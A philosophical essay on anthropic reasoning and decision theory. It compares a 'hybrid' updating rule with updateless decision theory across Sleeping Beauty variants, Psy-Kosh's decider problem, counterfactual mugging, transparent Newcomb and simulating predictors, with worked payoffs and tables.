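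Beauty can have the benefits of both if she ignores the colour when she revises her credences. In Conitzer's Dutch book, she keeps all four worlds, counts her bets in white and black rooms together, and refuses the bets. In the coordination game, she presses Left. But she needs a way to tell which evidence to ignore. As Conitzer notes, if both coins were biased, today's coin would be evidence about whether they match. Suppose each lands Heads with probability 2/3, and a ticket on a match costs 1/2 at every waking. If Beauty ignores today's coin, her best policy is to buy every time, which earns 1/9 on average, whereas buying only when she sees Heads earns 2/9.

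She can avoid this loss by keeping every world but still letting her act depend on what she sees. She then follows the best advance plan, at least as far as the coins are concerned. But "there is a white room in this experiment" is a world fact, and the hybrid rule was supposed to let Beauty learn such facts in the ordinary way. If she stands in a white room and still keeps a world without one, she needs a reason not to keep every other world that her evidence excludes, including the one where the passenger's train never stopped that night.

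## Being chosen to decide, and learning which copy you are

An agent following the hybrid rule must distinguish facts about the world from self-locating information. This is hardest when she learns that an experimenter has chosen her from a group. The same message can count as either kind of information, depending on whether the members of the group know their own names.

### Twenty copies in green and red rooms

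In 2009 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a puzzle in which an experimenter copies a sleeping person, so that twenty identical people wake up. A fair coin decides the colours of their rooms. After Heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red ones. After Tails, two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red ones. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. He does so only if they all say yes. The copies care about one another, so each wants the largest total for all twenty.

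After Heads the deal brings in 18 × 1 − 2 × 3 = 12, and after Tails it brings in 2 × 1 − 18 × 3 = −52. A policy of saying yes in green rooms is therefore worth

1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −20

in advance. But a thirder who wakes in a green room gives Heads a probability of 90%, because there are nine times as many green rooms after Heads. If she assumes that the others will answer as she does, she values the deal at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.6 and says yes.

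Under the hybrid rule, she refuses the deal. There are green rooms whichever way the coin landed, so she can't rule out either outcome, and she still values the deal at −20.

Yudkowsky at first thought this was the evidential thirder's usual mistake of counting the winners twice, but he then noticed that the puzzle remains when the stake doesn't grow with the number of copies. Suppose the copies care only about how many paperclips exist, and saying yes creates one paperclip after Heads and destroys three after Tails. The thirder now values saying yes at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, although the policy is worth −1 in advance. Eighteen copies together produce the single paperclip, but each values it as if she had produced it alone.

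The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should claim only her share of the responsibility, which is 1/18 after Heads and 1/2 after Tails. The sum becomes

0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1

and she refuses. This is the advance value of −1 divided by ten, the average number of green rooms. Dividing by the number of copies undoes the weights that thirding added.

A causal thirder made good choices in most of Beauty's games, but here her choice depends on what she expects the others to say. If she expects them to refuse, her answer makes no difference. If she expects them all to agree, her yes completes the original deal, which she values at 5.6, so she agrees too. When each copy says yes with probability *p*, the advance value is

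6*p*¹⁸ − 26*p*²

The slope at *p* = 1 is 56, an average of 5.6 for each of the ten green rooms. A causal thirder can get stuck at unanimous agreement, because lowering *p* slightly makes things worse, even though unanimous refusal would be better by 20.

### One decider or nine

The commenter Psy-Kosh pointed out that the puzzle doesn't need copies, since twenty ordinary people could draw marbles from a bucket that contains either eighteen green ones or two. An online discussion, *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, restates the idea with ten people who all want to raise money for the same charity. An experimenter puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, he makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider", and if it lands Tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others, and then asks every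 decider to say "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

| Answer of all deciders | Donation after Heads | Donation after Tails | Expected in advance | Expected by a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

The best advance plan is for everyone to say nay. The last column shows what happens when person 3 learns that she is a decider. At the start there are twenty equally likely worlds, and each of the ten people is the sole decider in one and the only person left out in another. The news rules out the nine worlds in which someone else decides alone and the one in which she is left out. Of the ten remaining worlds, nine are Tails worlds, so she values yea at 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910.

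"Person 3 is a decider" is a world fact that anyone could check on the experimenter's list, so under the hybrid rule person 3 has to learn from it in the ordinary way. If she follows the wide version and assumes that the other deciders reason as she does, she says yea. The other deciders do the same, and the charity receives $550 on average instead of $700.

As in the green rooms, agreeing does well in the world where many people are asked and badly in the world where few are. Yet an agent who follows the wide version sticks to the plan when it is an unnamed copy and abandons the plan when it is person 3.

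The strict version doesn't settle the matter. Person 3 then counts only the effect of her own answer and has to estimate what the others will say. Suppose that the other eight deciders, if they exist, all say yea with probability *P* and otherwise all say nay. Her options are worth

yea = 10 + 900*P*

nay = 70 + 630(1 − *P*)

Yea is better when *P* is above about 0.45. Whether the group expects yea or nay, no decider has a reason to answer differently.

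### Worlds in which somebody else decides

Person 3 is right to be 90% confident of Tails. That figure follows from counting the twenty worlds, and halfers and thirders agree on it, though some participants in the discussion doubt it. Judged by the advance plan, her mistake is in how she uses the figure.

Another participant traces the problem to the cases where the experimenter doesn't choose her as a decider. Heads is then 90% likely, and a policy of saying yea is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, compared with 910 when she is a decider. She has an even chance of being chosen, so the policy's overall expected value is the average of the two, 550. When she learns that she is a decider, she excludes the worlds where she isn't one, which raises the average. But other people decide in those worlds, and they reason as she does. Beauty made the same mistake when she excluded a world with a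 black room but still counted her bets in black rooms elsewhere.

The update does help in a variation from the same discussion. An outsider opens one door without knowing who is behind it, then decides for the whole group. She says yea if she finds a decider, expecting $910, and nay if she finds anyone else, getting $700. Each happens half the time, so she averages $805, which is better than she could do by answering without looking. Here nobody else acts in the cases she has ruled out. But if a host who knows the experimenter's list always shows her a decider, she learns nothing about the coin and should say nay.

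The deciders as a group are in the position of this second outsider. One participant says that the group always hears that it has been chosen, so it keeps its probability of Tails at 1/2. Person 3 could have received a different message, but the donation depends on a policy that somebody carries out either way.

Bostrom's division of responsibility also works here. A decider who claims a ninth of the donation after Tails values yea at 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 and nay at 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are the advance values divided by five, the average number of deciders. But a ninth is hard to defend as a measure of her influence, because if the other eight say yea, her nay alone costs the charity the whole $1,000.

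Another reply compares the deciders to two friends who have agreed to meet at a pizzeria. One of them notices a better pizzeria nearby but goes to the agreed one because she would rather eat with her friend. The analogy explains why a decider shouldn't switch to yea alone, but not why the deciders shouldn't all switch together, which each of them expects to happen under the wide version.

### A number on the arm

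The green rooms problem becomes Psy-Kosh's problem if the copies are numbered and can read their own numbers. Suppose the experimenter tattoos the numbers 1 to 20 on their arms and assigns the rooms at random. A copy wakes in a green room and sees a 7 on her arm. "Number 7 is in a green room" is a world fact, with a probability of 90% after Heads and 10% after Tails. The Halfer Rule therefore raises her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 9/10. Under the wide version, she now values the original deal at +5.6, up from −20 before she looked.

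She would have reached the same answer whichever number she saw, and the number alone gives no evidence about the coin. Before looking, she can foresee that everyone in a green room will look, say yes and lose 20 on average, so she would pay to keep her sleeve down.

An irrelevant detail, like the fly in Beauty's room, can do the same. If each room independently has a 1/10 chance of containing a spider, a copy in a green room who sees a spider raises her credence in Heads to about 82% and values the deal at about +0.3.

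The distinction between the two kinds of information is still coherent. "Number 7 is in a green room" is about the whole world, while "I am number 7" and "I am in a green room" are about the copy's place in it. But the two first-person facts together imply the fact about the world. So even if a copy learns nothing about the world from its number alone, knowing the number can let it learn something about the world from another self-locating observation, such as the color of its room.

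*Outlawing Anthropics*, a later online discussion of Yudkowsky's puzzle, contains a dispute about this. One contributor wants to restate every claim about "me" as a claim about a whole world, and recommends imagining numbered copies to specify whose welfare an agent cares about. He keeps the probability of Heads at 1/2 for an agent in a green room. One critic answers that nobody observes the world from above, and that all evidence has the form "I have observed X". A second asks what happens when the copies' observations probably differ, but only in ways irrelevant to the problem. An agent who follows the wide version has no good answer to the second critic, because her choice can depend on such a detail.

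### Two copies and a button

Learning which copy you are can also change your choice without ruling out any possible world. The researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent who splits into two copies, A and B, who then live separate lives in identical surroundings. Each has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2, but if B presses, nothing happens. Both copies certainly exist, so neither is uncertain about the world.

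Before they see their letters, both copies have reason to press. If they care about their combined money, they gain $1 in total when both press. If each cares only about its own money, a copy that expects both to press gains an average of 1/2 × (−$1) + 1/2 × $2 = $0.50.

| What the copy cares about | Value of pressing, letter unseen | Value of pressing, on seeing A |
|---|---|---|
| The total for both copies | +1 | +1 |
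| Its own money | +0.5 | −1 |

The letter makes no difference to a copy that cares about the total. A selfish copy that sees "A" knows that it will pay and somebody else will benefit, so it refuses. A copy that values the other's dollar at a fraction *k* of its own gets 2*k* − 1 from pressing, so it presses if *k* is above 1/2.

The hybrid rule's formula gives the first row, because *U* is the value of the whole world. Selfish copies need different values in the formula, and the values that suit them before they see the letter stop suiting them afterwards. Christiano sees this as a question about values or identity. On his account, being updateless here means caring about copies who have seen something different. He adds that any two agents could gain by committing to value each other's welfare, and that copies are unusually well placed to do this because they start out the same and can easily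 see what a fair agreement would be.

But they have to make that agreement before A sees its letter, because afterwards A has only the cost left to consider. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* concludes that an agent who foresees such a conflict should, if it can, modify itself beforehand so that its values no longer depend on which copy it is.

*The I-Less Eye* contains a harsher version. Someone will copy you once and label the copies A and B at random. If A presses a button, A will be tortured; otherwise, B will be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you would want A to press the button. But if A chooses by what it expects to feel itself, it has every reason not to. *The I-Less Eye* uses the case to argue against subjective anticipation, the habit of looking ahead to certain future experiences as one's own. Someone who keeps the habit can reply that A is now a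 separate person and isn't bound by the earlier preference, much as DiGiovanni replies on behalf of Beauty.

Selfish copies can do better when their positions are symmetrical. In the Chocolate Dilemma, a form of the prisoner's dilemma that comes up in the discussion of Psy-Kosh's problem, Jimmy can take one piece of chocolate for himself or give three to Jenny, and Jenny has the same choice. Suppose they are copies who know their names. Under the wide version, each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, so it expects three pieces if it gives and one if it takes, and both give. Under the strict version, giving brings the giver nothing, so both take. In Christiano's case, the wide version doesn't help a selfish A, because A gains nothing when B presses its button.

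Selfishness also affects bets in the green rooms. *Outlawing Anthropics* describes a version where each copy in a green room decides separately whether to bet on Heads, winning 1 if she is right and losing 3 if she is wrong. A copy who cares about the copies' total winnings values the policy of betting at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 6 = 6, so she bets, even though her credence in Heads is 1/2. A selfish copy with the same credence values her own bet at 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1 and refuses.

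One critic finds it strange that altruism should affect a bet whose payoff goes to the bettor alone. The objection has more force if the original sleeper is one of the twenty and is equally likely to be in any of the rooms. Looking ahead to her own winnings, she values a policy of betting in green rooms at

1/2 × 18/20 × 1 − 1/2 × 2/20 × 3 = 0.3

so she wants to bet. If her credence in Heads is still 1/2 when she wakes, she refuses. The contributor who defends that credence accepts that this case is inconsistent over time. It is the reverse of DiGiovanni's red jackets, where a selfish halfer was too willing to bet. She could follow her earlier policy by adding up her own winnings over all the rooms she might have woken in, as Armstrong's physically selfish agents do.

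### Using a label without betting on it

A number on the arm can lead an agent astray, but ignoring such labels would often be a mistake. The absent-minded driver can expect to earn at most 4/3 if he has to treat both exits alike. If signs show him which exit he is at, he should continue at the first and leave at the second, which earns him 4.

He can plan this without asking how likely he is to be at either exit. Let *x* be his probability of continuing at the first exit and *y* his probability of continuing at the second. In the bar, the plan is worth

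4*x*(1 − *y*) + *xy* = 4*x* − 3*xy*

which is highest at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The labels let him choose *x* and *y* separately. They don't give either exit extra weight, because the probabilities in the sum belong to whole trips. When he reads "first exit", he looks up the matching part of the plan. A footballer whose coach puts her in goal does something similar. She may now use her hands, but she still judges a save by the team's score.

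*Another attempt to explain UDT* (updateless decision theory) expresses the starting point in a slogan about Sleeping Beauty: "You're all your copies at once." Until Beauty learns which day it is, she can act as though it were both Monday and Tuesday. Once she learns it, she can act differently on each day without having to stop caring about the other.

Copy A can treat its letter this way. The plan "press if you see A" uses the letter, and A still counts B's $2 after seeing it. A plan can also use the number on the arm if the experimenter gives different copies different tasks. The agent goes wrong only when she uses her number to update her probabilities for the coin and then counts the answers of copies with other numbers.

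### One plan for every label

When the best act for one label depends on what happens under another, the agent has to choose the acts together. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, found that his first version didn't always do this, and he proposed a fix in a 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In the first, the agent receives an input *X*, such as a letter or a number, and looks for the output *Y* with the highest value of

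EU(*Y*) = Σ*E* M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a complete account of how everything turns out, U is its utility, and M is its probability if the agent answers *X* with *Y*. The input doesn't exclude any possible history. It only tells the agent which of its answers it is choosing. In the second version, UDT1.1, the agent compares whole plans. Each plan *f* assigns an output to every input, and the agent looks for the highest value of

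EU(*f*) = Σ*E* M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

It then gives the answer that the best plan assigns to its actual input. This calculation doesn't use *X*, so every copy arrives at the same plan.

The article *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with an offer of $10 or $20. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result and asks which amount it wants. He also simulates what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent treats its simulated twin's answer as fixed, and thinks the twin asks for $20 with probability *r*, then asking for $20 is worth 20*r* and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − *r*). It therefore asks for $10 if *r* is below 1/3. Under UDT1.1, the agent compares plans that cover both coin results. Always asking for $10 pays $10, always asking for $20 pays $20, and the two plans that ask for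 different amounts pay nothing, so the agent always asks for $20.

An agent who assumes its twin will do whatever it does also asks for $20. But that assumption fails when the copies need to act differently. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each press Left or Right, and together they win $10 only if they press different buttons.

| How the copies choose | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Each assumes that the other presses the same button | No act looks better than any other |
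| Both ignore their numbers and toss a coin | $5 |
| Each treats the other's choice as fixed | $10 if their expectations fit together, otherwise nothing |
| Both follow the best joint plan | $10 |

If each copy expects the other to press Right, both press Left and they win nothing. A joint plan avoids this by assigning Left to copy 1 and Right to copy 2. The opposite assignment is just as good, but the copies run the same calculation, so they break the tie the same way. Each copy needs to know its number to follow the plan, although it learns nothing about the world from that number.

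The hybrid rule could adopt joint plans too. An agent would drop the worlds that conflict with her evidence and then choose the best complete plan for those that remain. This gets the numbered copies their $10, since they have no world to drop. It doesn't help person 3, because in the ten worlds she still considers possible, the best joint plan is for every decider to say yea, with an expected donation of $910. Each of the others reaches the same conclusion about her own ten worlds.

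If person 3 keeps all twenty worlds, the best plan is for everyone to say nay. She may still use her name and consider giving different people different instructions, but this wouldn't help, because mixed answers usually bring the charity nothing. For example, a plan in which only person 3 says yea is worth $355. She therefore says nay, as she would have if she had never learned her name.

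## Paying for a coin that fell the other way

Person 3 went wrong by dropping worlds in which other people were deciding. Counterfactual mugging involves only one person, who decides at most once, yet dropping a world still lowers her expected payoff. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes Omega, an honest predictor that can tell what people would do in situations they never face. Omega tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. It says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails.

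Nesov's setup rules out the easy reasons for her to pay. She will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn her anything later. She couldn't have committed herself in advance, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, because she heard about the deal only after the toss. The coin is also deterministic, so even if reality contains many branches, it landed tails in nearly all of them, and she can't console herself that other versions of her are collecting $10,000.

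### Why the hybrid rule refuses

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for this to work. If it is equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse, paying is the better policy whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

An agent who follows the hybrid rule learns that the coin landed tails. This is a world fact, so she rules out the heads world. In the tails world, paying costs $100 and brings her nothing, so she refuses. The wide version of the rule gives the same answer, because no correlated act in the tails world brings in any money. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents who follow CDT or EDT also refuse, while those who follow updateless decision theory pay.

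The railway that rewarded the passenger for a bet she never made exposed the same weakness. For any observation, the advance value of a policy is

P × In + (1 − P) × Out

where P is the probability that someone makes the observation, In is the expected payoff in worlds where someone does, and Out is the expected payoff in all other worlds. The hybrid rule chooses the act with the highest In. This matches the best advance plan if the act affects neither Out nor P. In the mugging, paying lowers In from 0 to −100 but raises Out from 0 to 10,000.

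A card game with no supernatural predictor has the same structure. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice receives a card that is either High or Low and may reveal it. Suppose she then loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is the probability an opponent who knows how she thinks assigns to the card being High. If her card is Low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows Low cards, a hidden card must be High, so she loses $1 whenever she has a High card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, the opponent can only assign 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. An agent who follows the hybrid rule sees that her card is Low, stops considering the world where it is High, and shows the card.

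### A full box in plain sight

The hybrid rule can also fail because the act affects P. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* changes the original problem by letting the agent see what is in both boxes before she chooses. Box A contains $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would take only box B on seeing it full. Otherwise, Omega left box B empty.

Suppose she sees that box B is full. Under the hybrid rule, she drops the worlds where it is empty and compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, so she takes both. An agent who follows EDT takes one box in the original problem but both here, because she can already see the money and taking only box B would give her no further evidence about its contents. If she imagines taking both, she concludes that Omega has made a mistake rather than doubting her eyes.

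But Omega rarely fills the box for someone who reasons like this. If its predictions are 99% accurate and she takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, her two possible policies compare as follows:

| On seeing a full box | Chance of a full box (P) | Payoff if full (In) | Payoff if empty (Out) | Advance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

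She loses here because her policy makes the good observation rare. In the mugging, half the time she hears that the coin landed tails, whether or not she is someone who pays, and she loses by ignoring payments in excluded worlds. Ignoring those payments doesn't hurt her here, because Out is the same under both policies.

Arbital compares the transparent boxes to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts he will pay her once they arrive. In town, he is safe and has no selfish reason to pay, but someone who would refuse never gets there.

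An agent who knew the problem in advance could commit herself to taking one box, for instance by putting $1,001 in escrow and getting it back only if she does so. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that she would have to do this before seeing the boxes.

### Who receives the gain

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems by who benefits when an agent acts on an earlier plan. In "all-upside" problems, the agent is better off in the situation she is in when she chooses. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves, whom she no longer believes in when she chooses. Whether the plan is worthwhile in these problems depends on her prior probabilities. At Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if she gave heads a probability above 1/101 before the toss.

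A commenter objects that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of problem. The commenter sees a different distinction: in the mugging the agent exists whatever she does, whereas in an all-upside problem a different act could remove the world she is in. Demski agrees and restates the distinction as one between all-upside choices, which rule out worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, and mixed-upside choices, which take a gamble.

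The difference between real and imaginary gains doesn't justify the hybrid rule, because it doesn't always match the difference between self-locating information and facts about the world. The two do match in the cases of the absent-minded driver and the mugging victim. The driver plans across two exits on one highway and gets the benefit himself, while the mugging victim would be paying for somebody in a world that didn't happen. These cases seem to support ignoring self-locating information, where the gains are real, and updating on facts about the world, where they are imaginary.

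| What the agent has learned | The gain reaches her | The gain goes to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Only where she is | Driver who can read the exit signs | Copy A and its button |
| A fact about the world | Full transparent box | Counterfactual mugging |

The hybrid rule distinguishes between the rows, while Demski distinguishes between the columns. Copy A's button costs A money for B's benefit, even though both copies exist. The full box belongs on the left if Omega never makes a mistake, because then everyone who actually faces a full box takes only that box and becomes rich. If Omega can make mistakes, this classification is only approximate, since someone who faces a full box and takes both boxes leaves with an extra $1,000.

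A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the mismatch clearer. Omega tosses the coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 either way. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who never pays gets nothing. The gain is certain and goes to the person who chooses, so she doesn't need a prior probability for heads to see that paying is better.

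Under the strict version of the hybrid rule, the agent still refuses. After tails, she treats her response to heads as fixed, so paying only costs her $100, and after heads she reasons the same way. Under the wide version, she pays. Paying after tails is strong evidence that she would have paid after heads, and Omega rewards her for that in the tails world, which she hasn't ruled out. This reasoning depends on how closely her two answers are linked, and the link might be weaker if Omega asked for $200 after heads.

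In the symmetrical case, an agent can lose money by ignoring what she would have done in an excluded world, but that doesn't show she should care what anyone receives there. She can therefore pay in the symmetrical case and refuse in Nesov's case.

Timeless decision theory, a predecessor of updateless decision theory, also handles one kind of problem better than the other. According to Arbital, an agent who follows it takes only the full box, even without the updateless feature. She sees the million but reasons that box B would have been empty if her decision procedure had led her to take both boxes. She can therefore learn a world fact and still take account of how her policy affected it. Arbital counts a problem as fair for such an agent if her payoff depends only on how she acts on the inputs she actually receives. The mugging is not fair in this sense, because after heads her payoff depends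 on what she would have done after tails. Demski's distinction supports a rule like timeless decision theory better than it supports the hybrid rule.

### The case for refusing

The heads world is a hypothesis that turned out to be false, not a distant place where another copy lives. When Beauty counts Tuesday's bet on Monday, she counts money she will really win or lose if the coin landed tails. But in the mugging, nobody ever receives the $10,000, and paying only makes the one real person $100 poorer.

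DiGiovanni defends this view in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He compares his position on Beauty's bets to the claim that an agent who can commit before the mugging should commit to paying, but one who is "born into" the problem should refuse. In the comments, he adds that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds "when the real world has its own problems to fix".

The argument for paying also has disturbing consequences when the stakes are higher. In one scenario from a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. Another commenter says that someone who receives such a request has more likely gone insane than met Omega, which is good practical advice but avoids the question. If Omega were familiar and had a long record of keeping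 its promises, a fully updateless agent would have to weigh fifteen real deaths against a benefit that she knows nobody will get.

She must also decide which earlier standpoint to judge the deal from. Another comment introduces No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose she is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise contains Omega, ready to toss its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so refusing is better when *p* is above about 0.33. Defenders of paying can accept this, since the best advance plan depends on which predictors she is likely to meet. But she then has to estimate how likely she was, before Omega appeared, to meet each predictor, and act on that estimate even though she can now see which one she has met.

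Choosing a standpoint is even harder if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it would have paid her if a certain large number had been prime. The number isn't prime, so the world in which Omega pays her was never possible, but she couldn't have known this without doing the calculation. Demski asks how many quick tests for primality she should use before she settles on a policy. If she uses too many, she learns the answer and refuses to pay. If she ignores too much of what she knows, she may fail to understand the problem or accept a terrible deal, such as paying Omega because it would have been generous if the second prime number had been 4. Demski finds no clear line between too much updatelessness and too little, and suspects that agents may need only the all-upside kind.

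*Embedded Agency* notes another limit, which is that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

### The case for paying

A person who refuses to pay rejects the policy she would have chosen before the toss. If someone had explained the game to her then, she would have given up almost $4,950 in expected value to make sure she would pay. She has since learned only how the coin landed, and the policy already covered that case.

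One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks readers to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega apologises, saying it would have given them $10,000 but foresaw that they would refuse to pay after tails. Anyone who hears this will wish she were the kind of person who pays. The commenter argues that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who does X in situation Y has to do X when Y happens. Another reader replies that the imagined situation no longer applies, because the coin has already landed tails. The commenter explains why the disposition to pay is valuable, but someone sure she has lost the toss can still ask why she should act on it.

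Another comment gives a more ordinary example. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel they owe it to him, although paying now brings them nothing. As other readers point out, you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and he might have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would repay him. The example shows that people sometimes accept the cost of a good gamble after losing it, but it doesn't isolate the role that prediction plays in the mugging.

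In replying that no earlier self actually made the commitment, DiGiovanni assumes that a bad result is excusable when an agent can't bind itself. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used a similar idea in 2004 to defend standard decision theory in cases where it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected.

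The appeal to an earlier self doesn't cover every case. In one variant, Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green after heads. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody has an earlier self who was in a position to want the commitment. A defender of paying must appeal to a hypothetical standpoint from which nobody has yet seen the sky. The case for paying is therefore weaker than in Nesov's story, where the agent existed before she learned the result.

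### What "does not exist" means

Christiano doubts that people who defend refusing to pay have a clear idea of what doesn't exist. Suppose that only one of his two copies, A and B, exists, and that B receives money depending on what A decides. He asks in what sense A doesn't exist if its decision has this effect. Some version of A seems to be working through the same problem, and if it concludes that it exists, it is apparently mistaken. Christiano suspects that the puzzle comes from misusing the word "existence".

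He suggests that excluding the worlds where "you don't exist" should perhaps mean excluding those your present decision doesn't affect. That would keep the heads world in the mugging, because the agent's decision after tails determines whether Omega would have paid her after heads. It would also make the hybrid rule fully updateless, since dropping a world that the decision can't affect never changes which act is best.

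His doubt is most pressing if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, since the one asking whether to pay might be the copy. But Omega might instead infer her answer from her letters. Then nobody in the heads world is considering the request for $100, although she would still have refused it. She can accept that her character would have affected the heads world and still say that world didn't happen. Christiano's argument shows that an excluded world can depend on her choice, but it doesn't settle whether she should care about that world.

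In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai treats whether to pay as a question about values. He describes an agent who starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Such an agent refuses to pay the mugger. She could freeze her values as they are now, or rewind them to an earlier state if she thinks letting them narrow was a mistake. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Dai also considers that people might reasonably keep a seemingly irrational decision theory because they value having one that isn't too alien.

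Elsewhere he suggests a position between full updatelessness and dropping excluded worlds completely, in which the agent cares about them less. If she gives a dollar in an excluded world *k* times the weight of a dollar in a world that is still possible, she pays the mugger when

1/2 × *k* × $10,000 > 1/2 × $100

which is true whenever *k* is above 1/100. Dai's example changes the prize to $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, because the gamble gains her 50 cents on average, but an agent who discounts the excluded world even slightly refuses, since *k* would have to be above 100/101. The discount therefore lets her refuse marginal deals and accept excellent ones. Her earlier self would still object whenever the prize is larger than the price but not large enough to make up for the discount.

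Caring less is also harder to define when the act affects whether a world is excluded. Suppose she keeps her original probabilities in the transparent Newcomb problem but gives no weight to worlds where box B is empty. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 10,010, so she takes one. If she first subtracts $2,000,000 from every outcome, taking one box is worth 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × (−999,000) = −9,990, so she takes both. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome never changes the decision in an ordinary expected-utility calculation, but it does here, so she also has to say how good or bad it is for a world to be one she doesn't care about.

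## Predictors that run a copy of you

The mugging victim keeps her $100 because she has ruled out the world where the coin landed heads. She would have less reason to rule it out if Omega made its prediction by running a detailed simulation of her and telling the simulation that the coin had landed tails. The simulation would hear the same words and think the same thoughts, so she couldn't tell which of the two she was.

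### Real or simulated

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, applies this idea to Newcomb's problem. He argues that the only plausible way to predict people's choices accurately is to measure their brains and simulate them. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is conscious, and the person choosing can't know that she isn't the simulation. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. He thinks a predictor that could handle this would need a simulation so detailed that it would be another copy of her.

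If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is the real agent, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues suppose that she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Taking one box is then better by

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends it, although nothing she does affects the past. The hybrid rule puts the difference at $999,000, because it assumes that both instances make the same choice. It recommends one box even without a simulation. A full box and an empty one look the same from outside, so the agent drops no world, and taking one box is good evidence that it is full.

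The causal calculation assumes that the simulation cares how much money the real agent gets. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a simulation that doesn't. It will probably stop existing soon after it chooses, whatever it does, so an agent with this attitude should choose as if she were real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the agent never learns whether she is real or simulated. He adds that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about her own future. A selfish agent could answer that she will become her future self, whereas a simulation that ends never becomes the person it simulates.

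### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. In advance, taking one box is worth $750,000, and taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Such a predictor could work by tossing a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. If the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

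The agent is now in Sleeping Beauty's position. After Heads she chooses once, and after Tails she chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in reality. A thirder gives each of these three instances a credence of 1/3, while a halfer gives 1/2 to the one after Heads and 1/4 to each of the two after Tails. The table compares their choices when the transparent box holds $1,000 and when it holds $400,000.

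| Agent | Credence in being the simulation | Gain from taking one box, $1,000 in the other | Gain with $400,000 in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | $332,667 | $66,667 |
| Causal halfer | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| Hybrid rule | Not needed | $499,000 | $100,000 |

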